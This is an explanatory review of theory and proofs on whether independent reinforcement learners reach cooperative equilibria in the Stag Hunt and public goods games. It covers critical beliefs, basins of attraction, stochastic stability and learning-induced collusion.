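# Do Independent Reinforcement Learners Cooperate? Evidence from the Stag Hunt and Public Goods Games

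## The two games and the learners that play them

A reinforcement learner is a program that improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward, and shifts towards the actions that have earned high rewards. When several such programs share an environment, the simplest way to train them is to let each one learn from its own actions and rewards, treating the others as part of the environment. Programs trained this way are called independent learners. Researchers who want to know whether they cooperate often start with two small games, the Stag Hunt and the public goods game. Both can be social dilemmas, meaning that individually sensible choices can leave everyone worse off than joint cooperation would. A player in the Stag Hunt holds back from cooperating because it is risky, while a player in the usual public goods game holds back because cooperating loses money whatever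 the others do.

### The Stag Hunt

The stag hunt story comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who imagined men hunting a deer together and one of them leaving his post to chase a passing hare. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) reduces the story to a single choice for each hunter, deer or hare. A hunter can catch a hare alone but needs help to catch a deer, which is worth far more. Skyrms finds the same structure in David Hume's example of two men rowing a boat. If only one rows, the boat goes nowhere and he wastes his effort.

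Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, give each hunter 2 for a joint stag hunt and 1 for hare, and vary the payoff for hunting stag alone. With that last payoff at −1, the game looks like this (the row player's payoff comes first):

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 2, 2 | −1, 1 |
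| **Hunt hare** | 1, −1 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing its own alone. This table has two pure ones, "pure" meaning that nobody randomises. When both hunt stag, a player who switches to hare drops from 2 to 1. When both hunt hare, a player who switches to stag drops from 1 to −1. The other two cells fail the test, since the lone stag hunter would be better off with a hare. (A third equilibrium exists in which both players randomise, but Peysakhovich and Lerer set it aside because the learning dynamics push players off it towards a pure one.)

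Both players hunting stag is the payoff-dominant equilibrium because it pays every player more than any other equilibrium does. In a symmetric two-action game, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best against a partner equally likely to choose either action. Against such a partner, stag earns 2 half the time and −1 the other half, an average of 0.5, while hare always earns 1, so both hunting hare is risk-dominant here. The critical belief, written p\*, is the probability of the partner choosing stag above which stag is the better choice. In this table p\* is two thirds, so a hunter who thinks the partner is only slightly more likely than not to hunt stag still does better on average by hunting hare.

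Peysakhovich and Lerer call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant without qualification in their introduction, but whether it is depends on the payoffs. If hunting stag alone paid 0.5 instead of −1, stag would average 1.25 against the coin-tosser, and the stag equilibrium would be both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. With the other payoffs unchanged, stag is risk-dominant whenever the lone-hunter payoff is above 0. They also state the condition backwards in a footnote. The correct condition is that hare is risk-dominant when the critical belief is above one half. Skyrms uses 4 for the joint hunt, 3 for hare and 0 for stag alone, which raises the critical belief to three quarters. In all versions, hunting stag together pays more than hunting hare, and hunting hare pays more than hunting stag alone. Some versions also let a hare hunter earn a little more when the partner hunts stag, because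 there is less competition for hares.

### The public goods game

Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, write this game for n players who each start with the same number of coins. Each player either puts all its coins into a common pot or keeps them. A multiplier r then scales the pot, and all n players share the result equally, contributors or not. Player i ends with

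payoff of i = (r / n) × (total coins in the pot) + (coins i kept).

Papers also call r the multiplication factor, synergy factor or gain factor. Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, write the payoff as the player's share of the pot minus their contribution. This lowers every payoff by the starting endowment but does not change the incentives.

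Each coin a player contributes returns r coins to the group, of which the contributor gets r/n. In a group of five with r = 0.5, a coin returns only half a coin, split among five players, so contributing leaves both the group and the contributor worse off. The same is true in any group when r is below 1. At r = 3, a coin returns 3 to the group but only 0.6 to the contributor. The group does better if everyone contributes than if nobody does, but each player does better by keeping its coins. This is the classic public goods game, which covers every r between 1 and n. At r = 6, the contributor gets back 1.2 for each coin, and whenever r is above n, contributing benefits every player, including the contributor. When r equals n, the contributor breaks even.

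An example with two players who start with 4 coins each shows the change. At r = 1.5, if both contribute all their coins, the 8 coins become 12 and each player gets 6. If only one contributes, the 4 coins become 6 and each player gets 3, so the contributor ends with 3 coins and the partner, who kept 4, ends with 7.

| r = 1.5 | Partner contributes | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
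| **Keep** | 7, 3 | 4, 4 |

| r = 3.5 | Partner contributes | Partner keeps |
|---|---|---|
| **Contribute** | 14, 14 | 7, 11 |
| **Keep** | 11, 7 | 4, 4 |

At r = 1.5, keeping is worth 1 more than contributing, whatever the other player does. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to keep and get 4 each, although they would get 6 each if both contributed. With two players, this is the prisoner's dilemma. At r = 3.5, contributing is worth 3 more than keeping, whatever the other player does.

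The r = 3.5 table can mislead anyone who compares players instead of actions. When one player contributes and the other keeps, the keeper earns 11 and the contributor earns 7. A player who copies whoever earned more would copy the free rider, even though contributing is the better choice for everybody. Zheng and colleagues distinguish this kind of imitation, which is common in evolutionary models of cooperation, from reinforcement learning, where a player scores its own actions by their outcomes. Independent learners can't imitate in this way because they never see the other player's payoff.

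The main contrast between the games shows up in a test from *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026), a monograph that translates game theory into the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The test fixes the partner's action, which leaves the player an ordinary choice between two options with fixed payoffs. In the public goods game at r = 1.5, keeping earns 7 and contributing earns 6 if the partner contributes, and keeping earns 4 and contributing earns 3 if the partner keeps, so keeping is better either way. In the Stag Hunt, the better action depends on the partner. Stag earns 2 and hare earns 1 if the partner hunts stag, but stag earns −1 and hare earns 1 if the partner hunts hare. Players of the Stag Hunt therefore have to guess what their partner will do, which is unnecessary in the one-shot public goods game when r is between 1 and n.

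The contrast disappears if the pot pays out only when contributions reach a minimum total. *Optimal strategies and cost-benefit analysis of the n-player weightlifting game* describes the many-player Stag Hunt as a public goods game whose multiplier is zero until there are enough contributors. In the version in *Generalized Social Dilemmas*, contributors lose their stake when the group falls short. If the r = 1.5 game follows this rule and requires all 8 coins, two contributors still get 6 each, but a lone contributor now gets 0. A player who keeps their coins gets 4 regardless of what the other does. These are the payoffs in the Stag Hunt table above, doubled and with 2 added, so the critical belief is again two thirds.

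The public goods game is less like the Stag Hunt when the threshold is smaller than the whole group. Suppose four players have 4 coins each, r = 2, and the pot needs three contributors. If two others contribute, a player gets 6 by joining them and 4 by staying out. If three others contribute, the player gets 8 by joining and 10 by staying out. The game then has an equilibrium in which nobody contributes, as in the Stag Hunt, and others in which exactly three players contribute and the fourth free-rides.

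### How an independent learner updates

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the practical reason for training agents independently. With ten agents and five actions each, a single controller that chose for everybody would have to compare 9,765,625 combinations of actions, while an independent learner compares only its own five actions.

Q-learning, the method in many simulations of these games, keeps a running estimate Q of the long-run reward of each action. Zheng and colleagues write the update, made after each round, as

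Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [reward + γ max Q(s′, ·)].

Here a is the action just taken, s is the state, or what the learner observes before acting, and s′ is the next state. The last term is the value of the best action available in s′. The learning rate α sets how far a new experience moves the old estimate. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of future rewards relative to present ones. The learner usually picks the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε, the exploration rate, it picks at random. This keeps it from permanently abandoning an action after a bad start.

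Suppose a learner in the Stag Hunt values stag at 1.5 and hare at 1, with α = 0.1 and, for simplicity, γ = 0. It hunts stag, its partner goes for hare, and it receives a reward of −1. Its new estimate for stag is 0.9 × 1.5 + 0.1 × (−1) = 1.25, which is still higher than its estimate for hare. A second hunt with the same outcome would lower the stag estimate to about 1.03, and a third would lower it to 0.82, after which the learner would prefer hare. The estimate for hare stays at 1 throughout because the update changes only the value of the action taken.

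With γ = 0.5, the estimate after the first step would have been 1.325, because the learner adds half of its highest current estimate to the reward. For a learner with only one state, this term adds the same amount to both actions once the estimates have settled, so it cannot change which action has the higher estimate against a fixed partner. It can still affect learning before then, because the learner updates the two estimates at different times.

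Policy gradient methods adjust the action probabilities directly, without the estimates, in the direction that raises expected reward. With two actions, a single adjustable number θ sets the probability of stag, x = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ)), which is 0.5 when θ = 0. In the simplest version, the learner adds η × reward × (1 − x) to θ after hunting stag and subtracts η × reward × x after hunting hare, where η is a step size. If a learner with η = 0.1 starts at even odds and hunts stag alone, the reward of −1 moves θ from 0 to −0.05, and the probability of stag falls from 0.5 to about 0.488.

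Any single step depends on luck. The average step is more informative. If the partner hunts stag with probability y, stag earns 3y − 1 on average against 1 for hare, and θ moves on average by

η × x(1 − x) × (3y − 2).

When the partner is equally likely to play stag or hare, the last bracket is −0.5 and the learner drifts towards hare. The bracket is positive only when y exceeds two thirds, which is the critical belief. In the two-player public goods game, the same calculation replaces the bracket with a constant, −1 at r = 1.5 and +3 at r = 3.5, which does not depend on y. The factor x(1 − x) is close to zero when x is near 0 or 1, so a learner that almost always chooses the same action changes its behaviour very slowly.

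### When the partner is learning too

The guarantees for single-agent reinforcement learning require an environment whose rules don't change. In the standard model, the Markov decision process, rewards and next states can be random, but their probabilities given the state and action must stay fixed. A partner with a fixed strategy meets this condition even if it acts randomly, but a partner that is also learning does not, because its strategy changes.

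*Non-stationarity* is the general term, and *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026), on multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL), also uses the more descriptive "moving target problem". In the Stag Hunt, for example, a partner that is a Q-learner with ε = 0.1 picks at random 10% of the time. Half of those picks are its favourite action, so it plays its favourite 95% of the time. While the partner favours stag, hunting stag is worth 1.85 on average to the learner. Once the partner favours hare, hunting stag is worth −0.85. The payoff table has not changed, and the learner may not have changed either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that an agent's expected return can change while its own policy and the objective environment stay the same, which voids the convergence guarantees of the single-agent algorithms.

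Garrido-Merchán points out that, in practice, Q-learning's target values shift as the other agents learn, and stored experience describes how partners used to behave. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Decentralized Learnable Reward Shaping* (2025) similarly argues that other agents' changing policies bias policy gradients, so the average update no longer equals the true gradient of expected reward. That claim is a little strong for games this small, where a fresh sample gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient against the partner's current policy. However, that gradient is out of date as soon as the partner updates.

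A learner can temporarily prefer the wrong action even in a game with an obvious best one. At r = 1.5, suppose a Q-learner values contributing at 6, from earlier rounds when its partner contributed, and keeping at 4, from recent rounds when its partner did not. It will rank contributing first, although keeping was always worth 1 more. Its next contributions will correct this mistake by bringing in only 3 each, which lowers the estimate. The Stag Hunt has no such correction. If both learners stop hunting stag because each saw the other stop, their new estimates are accurate, but only because each learner's choices changed the other's.

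Independent learning can succeed without a convergence guarantee, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that it often works surprisingly well when the agents are alike and rewards are frequent. Peysakhovich and Lerer regard convergence problems as largely separate from those caused by the incentives. They argue that if independent learners do settle on deterministic strategies, those strategies form a Nash equilibrium. The one-shot public goods game with r strictly between 1 and n has only one such equilibrium, the bad one in which nobody contributes, while the Stag Hunt has two.

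### Many rounds, with and without memory

Learners need many rounds to learn anything, so every experiment repeats its game many times. In what game theorists call a repeated game, players can also react to past moves. A learner without memory has a single state. It can hunt stag more or less often as its estimates change, but it cannot follow a rule like "hunt stag if the partner did so last time". Peysakhovich and Lerer study learners of this kind and borrow a phrase for the set-up, "games that are played repeatedly without being repeated games". For a Q-learner to react to past moves, its state must include them. Zheng and colleagues report that the choice of state varies a great deal between studies. Some learners see only their own last action, so they have some memory but cannot directly see what the partner did. Others also see their neighbours' actions.

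Repeated play can make contributing an equilibrium in the public goods game. Suppose both players at r = 1.5 follow a "grim trigger" strategy, contributing until the partner keeps its coins once, then keeping forever. Contributing throughout brings 6 every round, while cheating brings 7 once and 4 in every round after that. With future rewards discounted by γ per round, contributing is at least as good when 6/(1 − γ) ≥ 7 + 4γ/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ ≥ 1/3. Garrido-Merchán does the same calculation for a prisoner's dilemma with harsher payoffs (3 each for cooperating, 5 for cheating on a cooperator, 1 each for mutual defection) and gets a threshold of one half. More generally, the folk theorem shows that, under mild conditions, almost any payoffs that beat what each player could guarantee itself alone are the payoffs of some equilibrium if the players are patient enough.

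Keeping every coin in every round remains an equilibrium too. Skyrms illustrates the resulting choice with a prisoner's dilemma that has a 0.6 chance of another round after each one and allows only two strategies, the trigger and permanent defection. Against a trigger player, the trigger has an expected payoff of 7.5 and defection 7. Against a defector, the trigger expects 4 and defection 5. The best reply now depends on the other player's strategy, so repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt. Defection is risk-dominant in this one, because against an opponent equally likely to play either strategy it averages 6 and the trigger averages 5.75.

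Memory helps less in the Stag Hunt. Peysakhovich and Lerer point out that it cannot create a better equilibrium, since hunting stag together is the best possible outcome and is already an equilibrium of a single round.

This makes cooperation rates hard to compare across experiments on the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Garrido-Merchán argues that a reported rate reflects the learner's memory and discount factor at least as much as its learning rule. In his prisoner's dilemma, an experimenter who finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 may simply have crossed the threshold of one half. That threshold does not exist for learners without memory, because an action today can change how the partner responds tomorrow only by changing what the partner learns.

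## What proofs say about learning in the Stag Hunt

Theorems show that, under many learning rules, two independent learners in the Stag Hunt almost always settle on one of its two pure equilibria. Which one they reach is harder to predict, because it depends on where they start, how they update and how long they keep making mistakes. Nearly every result on this question involves the critical belief p\*.

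### The critical belief and the payoff for hunting alone

Call the payoff for hunting stag alone g, and keep the other payoffs from the table above: 2 for a joint stag hunt and 1 for hare. A hunter who expects the partner to hunt stag with probability p earns 2p + g(1 − p) on average from stag and 1 from hare. Stag is the better choice when p is above

p\* = (1 − g) / (2 − g).

With g = −1 this gives 2/3. A player loses 1 − g by hunting stag when the partner hunts hare, and 2 − 1 = 1 by hunting hare when the partner hunts stag. The critical belief p\* is the first loss divided by the sum of both, so it rises towards 1 as the payoff from hunting stag alone falls. *Population dynamics with a stable efficient equilibrium* gives the general version, with all four payoffs. If a hare hunter earned 1.5 instead of 1 when the partner hunts stag, p\* would rise from 2/3 to 0.8.

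Nobody receives g in either pure equilibrium, but before learners reach one, they repeatedly land in the mismatched cells, where one player hunts alone. Their payoffs there determine which equilibrium they move toward. Peysakhovich and Lerer add that in games with more than two actions, even an action that is not part of any equilibrium can affect where learning ends up.

The proofs also use p\* to classify starting points. Suppose each player holds a belief about how likely the partner is to hunt stag, plays the best reply to it, and adjusts it after seeing what the partner did. If both beliefs start above p\*, both players hunt stag, and seeing this raises their beliefs further. If both start below p\*, both players hunt hare and their beliefs fall. If the beliefs start on opposite sides of p\*, the outcome depends on whose belief crosses p\* first, which depends on the learning rule. With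 p\* at 2/3 and beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1, stag is certain from one ninth of starting points, hare is certain from four ninths, and the outcome from the remaining four ninths depends on the learning rule.

### Two learners following the gradient

Plain gradient ascent is the simplest rule that resolves those cases. It works like the policy gradient method described earlier, but updates the probabilities directly instead of updating θ. Let p₁ and p₂ be the learners' probabilities of hunting stag. The slope of learner 1's expected payoff, which sets how fast p₁ moves, is (2 − g)(p₂ − p\*), or 3p₂ − 2 for the running table. Learner 2's slope is 3p₁ − 2.

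If two learners start with probabilities 0.8 and 0.4 of hunting stag, the first learner's probability falls at rate 0.8, because its partner hunts stag too rarely, while the second's rises at rate only 0.4. The first learner's probability falls too far before the second's has risen enough, and both end up hunting hare. If they start at 0.9 and 0.5 instead, the first learner's probability falls at rate 0.5, the second's rises at rate 0.7, and both end up hunting stag.

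Adding the two slopes gives 3(p₁ + p₂ − 4/3). If the sum of the probabilities starts above 4/3 it keeps growing, and if it starts below 4/3 it keeps shrinking. The difference between the learners meanwhile dies away. So the dividing line between the two basins of attraction is

p₁ + p₂ = 2p\*.

*Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games* (Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues, 2024) derives the same line for symmetric two-player, two-action games with two pure equilibria. When p\* is at least one half, the stag basin is a triangle in the corner of the square of starting points, with two sides of length 2(1 − p\*) and an area of 2(1 − p\*)². At p\* = 2/3, that area is 2/9, about 22% of the square. When p\* is below one half, the hare basin is the triangle, and the stag basin covers the remaining 1 − 2p\*².

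| Payoff for hunting stag alone (g) | Critical belief (p\*) | Share of starting points that lead to stag |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | 78% |
| 0 | 1/2 | 50% |
| −1 | 2/3 | 22% |
| −2 | 3/4 | 12.5% |
| −5 | 6/7 | 4% |

Each equilibrium has the same payoff in every row. Learners follow these paths only on average, because luck in individual rounds, or a learning rule that penalises risk, can move a pair across the line.

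Hare also does well because the Stag Hunt is a potential game, meaning that a single score changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches action. The score here is 1 when both hunt stag, 2 when both hunt hare, and 0 when their actions differ. If one player switches away from joint stag, for example, that player's payoff falls by 1 and the score falls from 1 to 0. Learners that each follow the gradient of their own payoff are therefore climbing the same score, and its higher peak is at joint hare, even though both players earn less there than at joint stag.

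This shared score also makes convergence provable. Sakos and colleagues prove that a family of learning rules, including gradient ascent, reaches a Nash equilibrium in almost all potential games, provided every action starts with some positive probability. *Convergence and Price of Anarchy Guarantees of the Softmax Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhang and Doan, 2022) proves that softmax policy gradient, the method with the adjustable number θ described above, converges in the limit in potential games whose state can change from round to round. Learners could in principle reach the mixed equilibrium, where both hunt stag with probability 2/3, but gradient ascent leads there only from starting points exactly on the dividing line. *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games* (Panageas and Piliouras, 2014) points to a general result of this kind, that gradient methods reach saddle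 points only from a set of starting points with no volume.

### How other learning rules bend the line

Replicator dynamics come from evolutionary biology, where a strategy spreads through a population at a rate proportional to its payoff advantage. Applied to a learner, they multiply the gradient by x(1 − x), where x is the learner's own probability of stag. For a single population playing against itself, the dividing point is just p\*, so stag takes the top third of starting points in the running game. For two separate learners the line becomes a curve. At p\* = 2/3 it has a neat form:

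p₁² + p₁p₂ + p₂² = p₁ + p₂.

The curve bows towards the corners where one learner always hunts stag and the other never does. The stag basin covers about 26% of the square, compared with 22% under gradient ascent. Softmax policy gradient applies the factor x(1 − x) twice, once when the gradient changes θ and again when θ changes the probability. This bends the curve further and increases the stag basin to about 30%.

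The extra area comes from starting pairs such as 0.95 and 0.35. Their sum is 1.3, just below 4/3, so gradient ascent takes them to hare. Under replicator dynamics, the first learner's probability of hunting stag falls very slowly because 0.95 × 0.05 is small. The second's rises faster because 0.35 × 0.65 is larger, and both end up hunting stag. All along the straight dividing line for this game, the learner more likely to hunt stag is closer to 1 than the other learner is to either 0 or 1, so slowing learning near 0 and 1 favors stag.

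When stag is risk-dominant the effect reverses, because the stubborn learner near the line is then the hare hunter. At p\* = 1/3 the stag basin shrinks from 78% under gradient ascent to 74% under replicator dynamics and 70% under softmax. Sakos and colleagues prove that, in general, gradient ascent reaches the better-paid equilibrium more often than replicator dynamics exactly when that equilibrium is also risk-dominant. They also show that in those games gradient ascent from a random start achieves, on average, at least half of the best possible total payoff. This fits the geometry, since a risk-dominant equilibrium has at least half the square. There is no such guarantee when the better-paid equilibrium is not risk-dominant.

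The bending affects the stag share less than the payoffs do. In these examples, changing the rule moves the share by at most 8 percentage points, while raising g from −1 to 0.5 adds at least 40 under each of the three rules. When both learners start with the same probability, the threshold is p\* under every rule.

Stag is harder to reach with more players. Suppose a stag hunt pays 2 if all n players join and −1 otherwise, and every player hunts stag with the same probability p. Stag is then the better choice only if pⁿ⁻¹ exceeds 2/3, so p must be above about 0.82 for three players and 0.90 for five. In two-player, two-action games, the risk-dominant action always has the larger basin of attraction, but this is not guaranteed in larger groups. *Evolutionary and asymptotic stability in symmetric multi-player games* gives an example in which the risk-dominant action has the smaller basin.

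### Guarantees close to an equilibrium

Most reinforcement learning environments are too complicated to work out the dividing line. *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria* (Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues, 2022) proves a weaker but much more general result. It covers stochastic games, in which the players' actions affect both their payoffs and the next state, with any finite number of players, states and actions. In the version closest to independent learning, each player observes the state and its own rewards, estimates its gradient from one episode at a time, and explores less as training goes on.

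Giannou and colleagues' main condition is that the equilibrium is stable, meaning that from every nearby set of policies, the players' combined gradients point back towards it. They prove that policy gradient converges to a stable equilibrium with probability as close to 1 as desired if it starts close enough and the steps are small enough. For equilibria in which nobody randomises, they prove that a slightly modified algorithm reaches the equilibrium exactly after a finite number of updates. The modified algorithm adds up the gradient steps first and then converts the total into valid probabilities, which prevents a single noisy estimate from moving the policy off the equilibrium again.

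Both pure equilibria of the Stag Hunt satisfy the condition, because a player who switches alone loses by it in either case. The theorem therefore protects cooperation once it exists, and protects its failure just as well. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, make this their starting point: local convergence leaves open which equilibrium learners reach from an arbitrary start. (In their own Stag Hunt, ordinary policy gradient reached stag from 27.0% of a grid of starting points.)

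Giannou and colleagues explain why nobody should expect a stronger theorem for games in general. A game can have several equilibria, and gradient learning can get caught in cycles that contain no equilibrium. However close the players start to an equilibrium, an unlucky run of noisy gradient estimates can also push them out of its basin, and they may never return.

### Rare mistakes and the very long run

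If learners never stop exploring, they can also leave an equilibrium they have settled on. Over a long enough time they will leave both equilibria repeatedly, so their long-run behavior depends on how long they spend at each, not on where they started.

*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) and *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) work out this case by counting mistakes. In a group of ten, for example, each hunter looks at the last round and chooses the best reply to the share that hunted stag, but picks the wrong action with a small probability ε. In the running game, stag is the best reply only if more than two thirds of the group hunts it, which here means at least seven hunters.

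If everyone is hunting stag, four simultaneous mistakes leave only six stag hunters, and everyone's best reply in the next round is hare. Returning to stag takes seven simultaneous mistakes. When mistakes are rare, the chance of four in a round is roughly proportional to ε⁴ and the chance of seven to ε⁷, so the group leaves hare far less often than it leaves stag. With ε = 0.05, it leaves stag about once in a thousand rounds and hare about once in 12 million. It therefore spends roughly 99.99% of its time at hare.

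As ε goes to zero, the share of time at stag also goes to zero. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if its share of time stays above zero in this limit, so only hare is stochastically stable here. In a large group, play leaves stag when a fraction 1 − p\* of the players make mistakes, and it leaves hare when a fraction p\* do. Hare is therefore selected whenever p\* is above one half, which is the definition of hare being risk dominant. With g = 0.5, leaving hare takes fewer mistakes than leaving stag, so stag is selected instead. The payoff from the joint hunt affects which equilibrium is selected only through p\*.

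In Young's model, players respond to a random sample of the plays they remember, so his argument does not require many players to make mistakes at the same time. With samples of ten plays, four mistaken hare hunts by one side can lead the other side to switch from stag to hare, and seven mistaken stag hunts can lead it to switch from hare to stag.

A Q-learner has no beliefs about its partner, but exploration can shift its value estimates in a similar way. With the earlier settings of γ = 0 and α = 0.1, a learner that values stag at 2, because every hunt has succeeded, needs four lone hunts in a row to bring that estimate below the value of hare. A learner that values stag at −1, because every hunt has failed, needs eleven joint hunts in a row to raise the estimate above hare. In general, the learner needs about ln(p\*) / ln(1 − α) failures to give up on stag and ln(1 − p\*) / ln(1 − α) successes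 to take it up. The two numbers are equal when p\* is one half. This calculation covers only one learner's estimates and doesn't prove anything about two learners, but it is consistent with selection of the risk-dominant equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán treats the selection of that equilibrium by noisy independent learners as an established result, and lists it among the places where the analogy between game theory and single-agent learning fails.

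The main reservation about stochastic stability is how long selection can take. In a group of 100 hunters, leaving stag takes 34 simultaneous mistakes. If each hunter makes a mistake in 1% of rounds, the chance of this in any given round is about 3 in 10⁴², so a group that starts at stag will stay there for longer than any experiment could run. As the mistake rate approaches zero, the long-run probability concentrates on one equilibrium, but the expected time to reach it from the other grows without bound. For a large group that mixes freely, the starting point is a far better predictor of play than stochastic stability.

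Ellison (1993) replied in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* that the wait can be short if players interact only with their neighbours. Suppose the 100 hunters stand in a circle, each playing with the two people next to them, and two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake. Each of them has one neighbour hunting hare and one hunting stag, which is below the two-thirds share that stag requires, so both stay with hare. The hunters on either side of the pair are in the same position, so they switch too. Hare spreads by one hunter in each direction every round and takes over the circle in about 50 rounds. At a mistake rate of 1%, some adjacent pair makes this double mistake about once in 100 rounds.

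Stag cannot spread back in this way. The hunters at the edge of any block of stag hunters have one neighbour hunting hare, so they switch to hare and the block shrinks. When stag is risk-dominant, stag spreads from a single pair instead. So whether the long-run theory applies to a training run depends a lot on who plays with whom. It is most relevant to small groups, learners who play only their neighbours, and learners who explore often.

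### Learners that explore more when they earn less

The mistake-counting argument assumes that a player is equally likely to err at either equilibrium. An ε-greedy Q-learner fits this assumption because it explores at the same rate regardless of its payoffs. In *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (October 2026), Wang and Wu study learners whose exploration depends on their payoffs and reach a different result about which equilibrium learning selects.

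Training in their model runs in long blocks. Each player holds a belief about the other players' policies and plays a slightly randomised best reply to it for the whole block. At the end, the player may test the belief against what it observed. If the belief fails, the player draws a new one at random. If it passes, the player usually keeps it but still draws a new one with probability ξ^f(V), where ξ is a small number, V is the long-run payoff the player expects, and f is an increasing function that the designer chooses. A player who expects a higher payoff therefore explores less.

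Suppose f(V) is the average payoff per round. Each player then explores with probability ξ² at joint stag and ξ at joint hare. With ξ = 0.01, that is once in 10,000 successful tests at stag and once in 100 at hare. One player can upset an equilibrium, because its new belief can lead to behaviour that contradicts everyone else's beliefs, and the others then start redrawing theirs too. How long an equilibrium lasts therefore depends on the player with the lowest f(V), who explores most often. Wang and Wu prove that, as ξ goes to zero, the process spends nearly all its time at approximate equilibria that make the lowest f(V) among the players as high as possible.

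In the Stag Hunt with a common f, that means joint stag. The payoff g for hunting alone does not affect this result, so these learners would choose stag as readily at g = −5 as at g = 0.5. A designer can also influence which equilibrium the players reach by giving them different functions. If one player's f(V) is the lowest at every equilibrium, the process favours that player's best equilibrium.

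The same mechanism can also select an outcome that benefits the players at everyone else's expense. Wang and Wu apply it to Cournot competition, a standard model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The firms would all earn more if they all produced less, but in a single round each one gains by producing more. As in the public goods game, joint restraint can become an equilibrium when play is repeated. Wang and Wu prove that if the firms are patient, remember enough rounds and observe each other's output accurately enough, there are learning settings for which every stochastically stable outcome is collusive. The lowest profit among the firms is then higher than it would be under competition. If the firms are identical and the best joint plan splits output equally, profits can come arbitrarily close to those of a monopoly. A longer memory never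 lowers the firms' own estimate of the worst-off firm's payoff in the outcome that learning selects.

The proof relies on a temporary version of the grim trigger. Firms restrict output until they see a sign that someone may have cheated, return to competitive output for a fixed number of rounds, and then restrict output again. The punishment has to last long enough for the lost profits to outweigh the one-off gain from cheating. Each firm only needs to explore less when its own profits are high, and doesn't have to be instructed to maximise joint profits.

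This is not a prediction about ordinary Q-learners, because Wang and Wu's players model their opponents and know the payoffs, while an independent learner does neither. Wang and Wu's players also update in coordinated blocks, and the repeated-game results require restarts from an empty history. Wang and Wu name these requirements as limitations, along with the growth in the number of states as memory gets longer. Players do not always have to see each other's actions, however. In the Stag Hunt, a player who tries stag can tell from its own payoff what its partner did.

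Earlier work that Wang and Wu review shows that the form of exploration matters even without beliefs about opponents. In log-linear learning, players are less likely to make a mistake the more it would reduce their payoff. Variants of this rule select the outcome with the highest potential, which in the running game is joint hare, with its score of 2. Other rules let each player experiment and then accept or reject the result based on that player's own payoff. Some of these select the pure equilibrium with the highest total payoff, which would be joint stag. Learners that see only their own rewards can therefore end up at either equilibrium in the long run, depending on how they explore.

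### Starting points, finite runs and large networks

The basin areas are probabilities only if starting points are spread evenly over the square, and training runs rarely start that way. A softmax learner usually begins with θ close to 0, so both learners hunt stag about half the time. Since one half is below the critical belief of two thirds, the average path leads to hare from essentially all such starts, rather than the 70% that the basin areas suggest. If an experimenter kept the same game and learning rule but drew each θ from a very wide distribution, most learners would begin almost fully committed to one action. About a quarter of pairs would agree on stag and a quarter on hare, and the remaining pairs would settle on the more committed learner's action. Given unlimited training time, the stag share would then approach one half. Researchers who don't know how the other agents began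 can use the theorems to locate the basins, but not to tell which basin the agents started in.

A run that stops before the first accidental switch shows which basin the learners started in, whereas stochastic stability describes an average over many switches. If the group of ten hunters starts on stag, stag hunting would usually last 100 rounds but would almost certainly collapse within 100,000. Researchers cannot use local convergence theorems to tell when a run is long enough either. The theorems require a start "sufficiently close" to the equilibrium and steps that are "small enough", and in a complicated game nobody knows in advance how close or how small that is.

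Large neural networks depart further from the proofs' assumptions. Giannou and colleagues prove their results for policies that store a separate set of probabilities for each state, and they leave deep reinforcement learning to future work. In a neural network, many states share the same weights, so hunting stag alone in one situation can make the agent less likely to hunt stag in others. The two-dimensional square also becomes a space with one dimension per weight. Sakos and colleagues note that computing basins of attraction is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known. They simulated games with up to 20 actions per player, and gradient ascent came fairly close to the best total payoff on average. But in those games the best-paid equilibrium was also the least risky, which removes the conflict between payoff and risk that defines the Stag Hunt. For games with that conflict, the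 practical method is to train from many starting points and count how often the learners end at stag.

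## What proofs say about learning in public goods games

In the Stag Hunt, the outcome depends heavily on the starting point, but in the one-shot public goods game, exact gradient learners end up in the same place wherever they start. Each coin a player contributes returns r/n to that player, so it changes their payoff by r/n − 1 whatever the others do. There is therefore no critical belief at which the better action changes, and no boundary between basins of attraction.

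### Why exact gradient learners stop contributing

An exact gradient learner follows the true slope of its expected payoff instead of an estimate from a few rounds. If x is its probability of contributing, that slope is (r/n − 1) times the number of coins at stake, which is a negative constant when r < n. Replicator dynamics and softmax policy gradient multiply this slope by factors that are positive whenever x is strictly between 0 and 1, so x falls towards zero from every starting point in that range, as it does under plain gradient ascent. Under replicator dynamics and softmax, a learner that starts at exactly x = 1 stays there because it never tries keeping its coins.

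When r equals n, the slope is zero and the learners stay where they started. When r is above n, they all end up contributing everything.

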